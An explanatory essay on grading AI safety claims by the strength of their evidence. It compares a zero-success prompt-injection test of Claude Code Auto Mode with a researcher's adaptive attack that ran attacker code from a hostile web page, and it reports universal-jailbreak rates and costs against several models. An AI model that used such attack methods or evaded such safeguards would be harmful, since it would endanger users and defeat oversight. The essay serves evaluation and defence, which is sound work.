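# Grading AI safety claims by the strength of their evidence, and testing them with held-out adaptive attacks

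## What safety claims are and why their evidence needs grading

A safety claim is a statement that an AI model, a safeguard or a deployment is safe in some stated respect. Developers publish such claims when they release a product, often in a technical report called a system card, and customers, regulators and other researchers act on them. The evidence behind a claim may be a careful experiment or little more than the opinion of the people who built the system, and readers can seldom tell which from the wording. Grading the evidence means saying how far it supports the claim, and under what conditions.

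Many of these claims concern safeguards. A safeguard, or defence, is anything meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Every test of a safeguard depends on an assumption about who is trying to defeat it. In the summer of 2026, two tests of Anthropic's Auto Mode safeguard used very different assumptions. The attack success rate was zero in one test and about two in three in the other.

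### Two tests of Auto Mode

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, is a language model that reads files, runs commands and fetches web pages on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each command or change to a file, but users soon stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Auto Mode replaces the requests with a classifier, a second model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

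An agent that reads web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to measure how often such attacks work. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success if it led to an action that would have done the user irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. No attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in Auto Mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent.

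When Anthropic published this result, it gave the software version, explained that Trajectory Labs had used its own browser connection instead of the companies' products, and conceded that a system built on classifiers does not eliminate risk. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, recorded a broader claim by Anthropic's Cat Wu, who told a conference audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A separate result of zero, from 129 browser scenarios, led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

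In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi (2026), tested whether the 0.00% would hold up against an attack designed for this product. The user asks Claude Code to summarise a web page that the attacker controls, and the attack succeeds if the attacker's code runs on the user's machine. Rehberger tried three variants five times each and summarised the success rate as "60-80%". Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes out of five, or ten out of fifteen in total. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger telling readers that the results are "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

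Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to his paraphrase, the company considers Auto Mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and makes no security guarantee. In this view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the machine and restricting its network access.

### How both results can be right

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, thinks the 0.00% was probably reported honestly but measured something narrower than most people would assume. That seems right, and the details of the two tests show how much narrower it was.

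Both figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that succeed under a stated rule for counting success, but they cover different kinds of attempts. Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 different scenarios, while Rehberger repeated variants of one attack that he already knew how to make work. If the commissioned test had included his attack as a seventy-third scenario, and it had succeeded in seven of ten runs, the overall rate would have risen from zero to 7 in 730, still below 1%. A user who meets that attacker faces a success rate of roughly 70%. The average covers only the listed scenarios, and an attacker has no reason to choose among them at random.

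An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a benchmark on which a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. A summary could report either number as the success rate. If the attempts were independent, fifteen of them would succeed about 38% of the time, so the successes probably cluster in certain scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the model Rehberger attacked, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, which makes it unusually robust by this measure.

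The commissioned test is also weaker evidence about Auto Mode than its place in the announcement suggests. Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios with Auto Mode switched off, and the recent Claude models failed only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. Auto Mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The zero failure rate with Auto Mode on is fair evidence that these models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence that the classifier adds anything. The same scenarios were informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's safeguard cut its failure rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

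Rehberger's attack may not fall under the claim at all. Willison came to agree with a reader who pointed out that the model never follows instructions planted by the attacker. Instead, the attacker arranges the environment so that the model's own reasonable choices cause the damage, which Willison prefers to call a confused environment attack. Under a strict definition of prompt injection, the attack therefore doesn't contradict the 0.00% figure. But a user who took that figure to mean that Claude Code could safely read a hostile web page would still have been wrong.

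Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, skill, knowledge, access and budget. The attacker in the commissioned test had prepared attacks against an older model and could not revise them after trying them on the new one. Rehberger, an expert, had read how the defence worked and could run the product himself while he refined his approach. Anyone with a subscription has the same access, though few have his skill.

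### Held-out attacks and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without reference to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted in response to the defence under test. A held-out attack is one that the defender did not see or train on beforehand. A test can be adaptive or held-out without being both, though people often confuse the two because both sound like "a new attack".

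School exams illustrate the difference between held-out and adaptive tests. If a student sits an exam she has never seen, written by someone who knows nothing about her, the exam is held out but not adaptive. If an examiner studies her weak points, writes questions aimed at them, and then gives her the questions to revise from, the exam is adaptive but no longer held out, and a good mark on it shows mainly that she revised.

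Auto Mode has been tested against both kinds. Heaton reads the 0.00% as resistance to "72 known attacks", but Anthropic says that the scenarios were held out from Auto Mode, so only the testers knew them. The attacks were produced by optimising against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular system, so these were adaptive with respect to Opus 4.7 but static with respect to Opus 5 in Auto Mode.

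Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, provides the reverse case. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find where the classifier failed. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Those attacks had been designed to beat the classifier, but Anthropic now knew them. On a second set that Apollo had held back, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

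| Attacks | New to the defender? | Designed against the defence under test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' scenarios, reported by Anthropic | Yes | No | 0 of 720 succeeded |
| Apollo's shared set, after the strengthening | No | Yes | No separate figure |
| Apollo's held-out set, after the strengthening | Yes | Against the earlier version | About half of earlier misses caught |
| Rehberger's attack, counted by Crosley | Yes | Yes | 10 of 15 succeeded |

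The headline figure from the Apollo work, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines the shared and held-out sets, so part of the improvement is on attacks that Anthropic had already studied. The held-out result is better evidence that the strengthening carries over to new attacks, as Anthropic argues. But testers ran the same attacks before and after the strengthening, so nobody in that exercise was trying to get around the new classifier.

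Anthropic does run its own adaptive tests. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports a browser test in which adaptive attackers succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model with extended thinking and no safeguards, a large improvement on the 31.5% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 3.70% is also about forty times the 0.09% from the commissioned scenarios. The two tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect adaptive attackers to succeed more often, since many other defences have fared worse once attackers adapted to them.

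### The shift from missing capabilities to safeguards

A coding agent that runs a stranger's code can seriously harm its user. Since 2025, the same kind of evidence has also had to support claims about mass casualties. Those claims usually concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who would be the victim in a prompt injection.

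AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two ways to show that a model is safe: show that it lacks dangerous capabilities, or show that it is safe even if it has them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the first. Then four of them said that their strongest models might give substantial help to extremists trying to make biological weapons. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI about Grok 4 in August. Each company's argument that its model was safe now depended on safeguards against misuse and security against theft of the model.

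The evidence they offered was very uneven. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though short of a full argument for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak, yet AI Lab Watch noted that the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent. (It allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow.)

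By July 2026 the newer form of argument had become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It lists the protections in place, including real-time classifiers and payments to outsiders who report flaws, and concludes that they make catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". It adds that with such protections in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, so Anthropic may discuss that question in less detail. For novel weapons and the automation of AI research, though, the *System Card* still argues that the model is not capable enough.

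A claim that a model lacks a capability can also fail, if testers fail to draw out what the model can do. AI Lab Watch thought the companies' earlier reports had not established their claims about biology. But if a model truly cannot help, it does not matter who is asking. Once it can, safety depends on how the safeguard performs against the most determined attackers, and an average over a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of that.

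Outsiders often cannot check the evidence for AI safety claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its risks are adequately mitigated. It describes an "evidential inversion", in which the more a claim matters, the harder it tends to be to reproduce. An ordinary capability score often comes with the questions that produced it, while the summary of an expert search for weapons-related risks may be a paragraph of prose with no protocol. This is a position paper, and its ranking of claims is the authors' judgement. It also cites a transparency index on which developers averaged 40 points out of 100, which confirms that disclosure is generally poor but does not test whether it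 is worst where the stakes are highest.

The Auto Mode announcement contains both kinds of claim. "None of 720 attempts succeeded" is descriptive. The claim that justified the new default is that Auto Mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests. More direct evidence on that claim comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Rehberger's result does not refute this comparison, since a user who approves nearly everything might well have approved his attack too. The experiment also does not show how users or Auto Mode would do against an attacker who adapts. In late October, Anthropic added an update above the August results, announcing that Auto Mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps as well. The company describes the August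 results as "specifically for Claude Code".

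## Stating a claim precisely enough to grade it

A reader can grade the evidence for a claim only if some result could have counted against the claim. Many published claims don't meet this condition. In 2025 xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons, which would be true however little the filters blocked. AI Lab Watch complained that the company never explained what "filters" meant.

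Usage policies have a similar problem. A policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks is a rule for users, so no test of the model could contradict it. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends that developers turn such rules into requirements on the safeguards, which must then prevent users from carrying out the attacks. It also recommends that developers state their assumptions and which attackers they are considering.

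ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard that has since been revised, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits. The statement also limits the uncertainty and specifies the period and conditions in which the claim holds.

### Descriptive and normative claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a rule for telling descriptive claims from normative ones in research papers. A claim is normative if researchers use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a release decision, to place a model above or below a risk threshold, or to show that safeguards are adequate. For example, "the model refused 94% of a set of harmful requests" is descriptive in a table of results, but becomes normative if the researchers cite it as the reason a model is ready for the public. They should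 then explain why the other 6% is acceptable.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, place inferential claims between descriptive and normative ones. An inferential claim generalises from the cases tested to a wider population. In their clinical trial analogy, the survival rate among participants is descriptive, and the expected survival rate among future patients is inferential. They use the term "evaluative claim", which corresponds closely to a normative claim, for whether the treatment is better once side effects and cost are considered.

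A refusal rate on test prompts is used to infer how a model will handle the requests that people will really send. This inference can fail badly. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found that some merely asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category against two OpenAI models. That rate may accurately count the answered prompts, but it is poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

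*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes criteria, which testers can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy, from constructs, which are abstract and which testers can only infer, such as intelligence. The brief recommends asking what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

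Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about other sciences would need more evidence, and the score gives little support to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning.

The brief concentrates on claims about capabilities, but its method is also meant for claims about risk. A refusal rate on a fixed list of requests is a criterion, while robustness is a construct, as are hidden properties such as how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. A model that refuses every request on the list may still answer the same requests when they are reworded, and one that refuses the reworded requests may still comply when a skilled attacker tries.

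### The claim inventory

Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to attach a claim inventory to any paper that makes safety claims about advanced models. The inventory lists each claim with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, who may see those materials, and the known uncertainties. The proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but a system card could equally include an inventory. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe five main types of claim.

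| Type of claim | Example | Materials needed to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a safety benchmark | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
| Reduction through alignment training | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Training configuration, the reward model that scored outputs, evaluation pipeline, base model | Reward model and pipeline |
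| Red-team summary | Outside experts trying to misuse the model found no help with weapons above a threshold | Protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak set, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreak set and scoring rules |
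| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methods, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Clear methods and independent access |

The last column is a judgement of typical practice, not a count, but it shows why percentages alone are hard to grade. A 99% refusal rate on jailbreak variants could mean that the model is very robust or that the variants were easy, and a reader cannot tell which without seeing the jailbreak set.

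Each inventory also includes a scope statement that identifies the system tested (a training checkpoint, say, or the version in production), whether the test ran offline or on the live product, which components were switched on, and what uncertainty remains. One sample claim, written about an invented model to illustrate the format, is that training "reduces refusal-rate" on a test set from 71% to 94%. The figures go up, so "reduces" is presumably a mistake for "raises". A reader can catch the mistake only because the claim gives both numbers.

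### What a gradeable claim must name

A claim about safeguards is ready to grade when it specifies the system version, the deployment configuration, the harm and its severity, the attacker, the attacker's budget, the rule for counting success, and the date.

The version matters because a new model can be safer in one respect and no safer in others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models for the safety organisation FAR.AI. They searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. Using attacks assembled by experts, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against xAI's Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. The claim "the new Grok is harder to jailbreak" is therefore true for biology but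 not in general. The date matters because people keep inventing jailbreaks after a model's release, which is why UK AISI recommends regular reassessment.

A deployment configuration is the model together with everything around it. As RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the same model can sit inside many systems with different filters, interfaces and risks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* builds this into its seven recommendations to developers:

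1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with how often they wrongly block harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful to someone attempting biological misuse.
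5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add compensating oversight wherever such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

Reporting by configuration would change published claims the most. A company that offers one model through a public app, an API and a programme for vetted biologists would have to make three claims, where it now tends to make one. The recommendations have not been through formal peer review, and the report acknowledges that current evaluations largely cover safeguards on the model itself, not parts of the wider system such as access controls and post-release monitoring.

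An overall refusal rate does not show how dangerous the answered prompts were. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) has 249 prompts on the most dangerous biological topics, 149 on research with both legitimate and harmful uses, and 144 that a model should answer. A model that refused 94% of the 398 risky prompts would answer about 24 of them. The rate would be 94% whether the model refused all of the most dangerous prompts or, because all 24 answers fell in that group, only about 90% of them. The 144 acceptable prompts prevent a model that refuses everything from getting a perfect score. The benchmark uses no jailbreak techniques, so its results cannot support a claim about jailbreaks.

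The attacker's skill can matter as much as the choice of model. When Timm and colleagues combined jailbreak techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were, under the same success rule. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The random search cost about $58 per success against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

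A budget includes the number of attempts. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had allowed its own method that many responses per request and a rival method only one. That study concluded that its own method was more effective, based on success rates of 89% for its method and 31% for the rival.

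The success rule has to specify who or what decides whether an attack worked. This judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If a share *p* of attacks truly succeeds, and the judge counts a share *T* of the real successes and a share *F* of the failures as successes, the reported success rate averages *Tp* + *F*(1 − *p*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for example, if *T* and *F* are 90% and 30% for one system and 76% and 16% for the other. A claim should therefore include the judge's error rates for the system being tested, not only its overall accuracy.

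A claim can include all seven things and still rest on weak evidence. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) scores the quality of a document separately from confidence in the evidence behind it, since a well-organised report may depend on tests that no outsider can inspect. Samadi also asks what decision follows from a claim. In addition to the seven things, a normative claim needs to state that decision and the standard the evidence is supposed to meet.

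### Rewriting "our model is robust to jailbreaks"

Suppose OpenAI said of GPT-5.6 Sol, "our model is robust to jailbreaks", and the only evidence was the test by Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI would have to narrow each part of the claim to fit that evidence.

In the precise version of the claim, "our model" is GPT-5.6 Sol as it stood in the week of 13 July 2026, and attackers could write its standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the descriptions of its tools. The claim no longer covers later versions, or products that use the same model with different safeguards.

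The more precise claim replaces "jailbreaks" with 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. Because 1,000 of the 1,500 were chosen at random, they permit some inference about the untested combinations, but not about techniques outside the set. The reworded claim also doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues deliberately left for a later version of their standard.

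"Robust" here means that no combination succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. This may be the largest concession, because a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests about explosives would not count as a failure, and neither would one that produced a single very dangerous answer.

The evidence supports the claim that remains, which should appear beside the claim most readers would have taken from the original sentence. The grades come from a five-step scale: speculative, argued, measured on known attacks, measured under held-out adaptive attack, and independently confirmed.

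> **Claim 1.** In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques against GPT-5.6 Sol, with control over the model's instructions, conversation history and tools. None succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in any of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). *Grade: measured on known attacks.*
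>
> **Claim 2.** An expert with the same access to that version, who spent two weeks revising attacks in response to the model's answers, would not find a jailbreak that met the same success rule in any of those domains. *Grade: speculative.*

FAR.AI is an outside tester, and OpenAI may not have seen its exact prompts before. This doesn't raise Claim 1's grade, because the techniques were mostly public and nobody adapted them to this model. The two weeks in Claim 2 are only an example, but the claim has to state some limit on effort, since few safeguards would survive unlimited effort.

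A developer could raise Claim 2 to "argued" by giving reasons for it, such as that the experts' attacks on Grok and Gemini might mostly have exploited weak points that random search had already exposed. The success rates of expert attacks and random search had a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs, which might suggest that a model with no weak points under random search has few for experts to find. This argument is weak because those experts were not optimising against any particular model. Neither claim establishes that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe enough to release, which would also require a standard for acceptable risk.

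### Objections to precise claims

A precise claim may help attackers, who can work out from the attacks it names which ones nobody tried. But a gradeable claim needs to state only the class of attack, the budget and the result, not the prompts. Timm and colleagues published abridged transcripts and shared the unredacted ones privately with the affected companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate the objection that the most important evaluations are too dangerous to publish, and would let qualified reviewers examine dangerous materials in confidence. If even that is impossible, authors should narrow the claim to what the remaining evidence supports.

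*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a proposed reporting standard and found that each included useful details the others lacked. Current omissions therefore do not seem to follow a consistent security policy. If one company can publish a detail, another needs a specific reason to omit it.

A public ranking makes it easier for malicious actors to shop around for the weakest model, which Timm and colleagues worry they will do. Someone who can find a universal jailbreak for $58 hardly needs the ranking, but customers and regulators who don't run their own tests do need it.

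The other worry is narrow compliance, where a developer that knows exactly what a claim covers fixes only those cases, or defines failure so that it never happens. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but useless. So even when a claim is precise enough to test, someone still has to ask whether the test concerns anything that matters.

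Timm and colleagues partly address this problem by treating passes and failures differently. Under their standard, a failure shows that a model lacks defences other companies already use, but a pass does not guarantee security. They also plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. Stating claims in pairs helps too. A developer that trained its model against the 1,500 combinations might get a better result on Claim 1, but Claim 2 would keep its low grade until somebody tested the model with attacks that adapt to it.

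## Scales for grading evidence and what each one measures

AI safety has no standard scale for grading claims from measured to speculative. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, knew of no standardised guidelines for how developers should assess their confidence in a safety argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's, which makes the two impossible to compare. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, searched the literature on AI agents for scoring that gives more weight to stronger evidence, and found it only in industry tools without peer-reviewed validation.

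The companies seem to recognise the gap. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027.

Researchers also invent scales for their own fields, and the same label can mean different things on different scales. In AgentStripes, which rates released versions of AI agents, E1 is the weakest evidence (documentation) and E5b the strongest (independent testing). *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, uses E1 for the most direct evidence and E4 for background. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) has seven levels,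 L0 to L6, for scientific findings made with AI. Each level specifies the wording that the evidence permits. At L0, a researcher may write only that an AI proposed a possible mechanism.

Medicine and computer security have older, more widely used scales. Neither field's scale fits AI safety claims without changes, but each addresses a problem that the newer scales must also address.

### GRADE in medicine

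The World Health Organization and many other bodies rate medical evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers take all the studies of one outcome, such as deaths within a year, and rate the certainty of that evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while very low certainty means they have very little confidence in the estimate.

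Randomised trials start with a high rating because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. Observational studies traditionally start with a low one because patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Reviewers then look for problems under five headings, lowering the rating by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one. Each heading has a rough counterpart in tests of AI safeguards.

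| Reason to lower | In a medical review | In a test of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors who assess the patients know who got the drug | The judge that counts successes makes more mistakes on one system than on another |
| Inconsistency | Studies find different effects and nobody can explain why | Testers get very different success rates from similar attacks |
| Indirectness | The patients were younger than those the claim concerns | The testers built the attacks against an older model |
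| Imprecision | Few patients died in either group | An attacker made only fifteen attempts |
| Publication bias | Researchers published only the favourable trials | The developer published only the favourable tests |

Reviewers can raise a rating for three reasons, mainly when the evidence comes from observational studies. The first is a large effect. They can raise the rating one level if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect. The third is that every plausible bias left in the studies would have hidden the observed effect.

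Under GRADE, one test can support different claims to different degrees. One such claim is that Auto Mode's classifier protects recent Claude models from prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios with Auto Mode on and off, which is a controlled experiment, so the evidence might start at high. But there were only about two successful attacks without Auto Mode and none with it, so the rating drops two levels for very serious imprecision. It drops another level for indirectness because the testers had built the attacks against an older model, which leaves the certainty at very low. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's comparable mode cut the number of successful attacks from about 137 in 720 to 42. Imprecision isn't a problem there, so the rating drops only for indirectness, to moderate. Another reviewer might lower the ratings by different amounts. Reviewers using GRADE are expected to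 explain their judgements, but they don't all have to agree.

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient will otherwise die. A developer could also have good evidence about a safeguard and still be wrong to release the model if the measured failure rate is too high.

The biggest difference between medicine and AI safety is that nobody in medicine is trying to make the treatment fail. A trial with thousands of patients predicts fairly well what will happen to similar patients next year, but thousands of attempts at fixed attacks may predict very little about next year's attacks, and running the same attacks more often wouldn't help. A reviewer could call this indirectness and lower the rating, but one or two levels seem too few when the test leaves out the attackers who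 matter most.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls, grade evidence by the strength of the attacker. Their best-known levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how rigorous an evaluation was, regardless of the product's security functions. Naik and colleagues treat this as a precedent for separating a rating from the evidence behind it. The EALs include five levels of vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators try to break the product.

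At level 1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether the product has them. At level 2, they also study the product's design and devise their own attacks. Both levels require the product to resist Basic attackers, so they differ only in how thoroughly the evaluators search for weaknesses. This is similar to the difference between testing a safeguard on known attacks and testing it with attacks designed against it. Levels 3, 4 and 5 require the product to resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High potential, respectively.

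Evaluators calculate an attack's potential by adding up points for what the attacker needs to carry it out. The values below come from version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology. The attacker, taken from Claim 2 about GPT-5.6 Sol, is an expert who spends two weeks revising jailbreaks.

| Factor | Possible points | The expert in Claim 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | Up to two weeks | 2 |
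| Expertise | 0 to 8 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | Public information only | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 to 10 | Unlimited access with no risk of detection | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | Standard computer | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. If the expert succeeded, the attack would rate as Basic and the product would fail all five levels. Two weeks of one expert's time is therefore a weak test by smart-card standards, and a developer whose model survived it would have shown little.

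A developer can raise the score by making the attack more demanding. Suppose the developer bans suspicious accounts, so the expert needs a few dozen accounts to finish the attack. If an evaluator counted accounts the way the methodology counts samples of a device, needing that many would rate as moderate opportunity, worth 4 points. The total would rise to 12, and the product could still meet the two lowest levels. The score can also fall, because once someone publishes a jailbreak, a beginner who copies it within a day scores 0 on every factor.

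The points are conventions that committees agreed on. They suit a device that stays the same after certification, but a language model may change every few weeks. The methodology also tends to treat an attack as something that either works or doesn't, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in fifty. The harder problem is that evaluators can score only the attacks they think of. Even at level 5, a certificate means only that skilled people looked for an easier attack and didn't find one.

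### Safety cases and confidence

A decision to release a model usually depends on several tests and the reasoning that connects them. A safety case organizes this evidence and reasoning into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long relied on safety cases, and AI developers have begun to adopt them.

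On 28 September 2026, OpenAI offered early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among processes already introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to the public. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. Because approval is a yes-or-no decision, an outsider who hears that a safety case passed doesn't know whether it rested on a hard test or on a plausible argument.

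Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, offer a way to tell these apart. They sort arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four types:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system couldn't cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
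- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

They give sixteen examples of such arguments and rate each for practicality, scalability to more powerful systems, and maximum strength, which is the most confidence the argument could give an evaluator. None gets full marks on all three. Maximum strength is a ceiling for a kind of argument, and a particular developer's evidence may fall far below it. GRADE's starting level also depends on the kind of evidence, but reviewers can move up from it as well as down.

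A claim that a model resists jailbreaks falls under trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues note that this argument can fail if evaluators put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users collectively do after release. This is almost certain for a popular product, since a few dozen testers can't match millions of users. They also recommend that an outside team write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would consider alongside the developer's safety case.

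Barrett and colleagues tried to express confidence in a safety case as a probability. They distinguish this confidence from any probability stated in the claim itself, and compare it to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, one can be 95% confident in the prediction. A developer can therefore make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence. For example, Claim 1 about GPT-5.6 Sol covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, so it deserves a good deal of confidence. Claim 2 is stronger because it covers an expert's best efforts, and it deserves little confidence.

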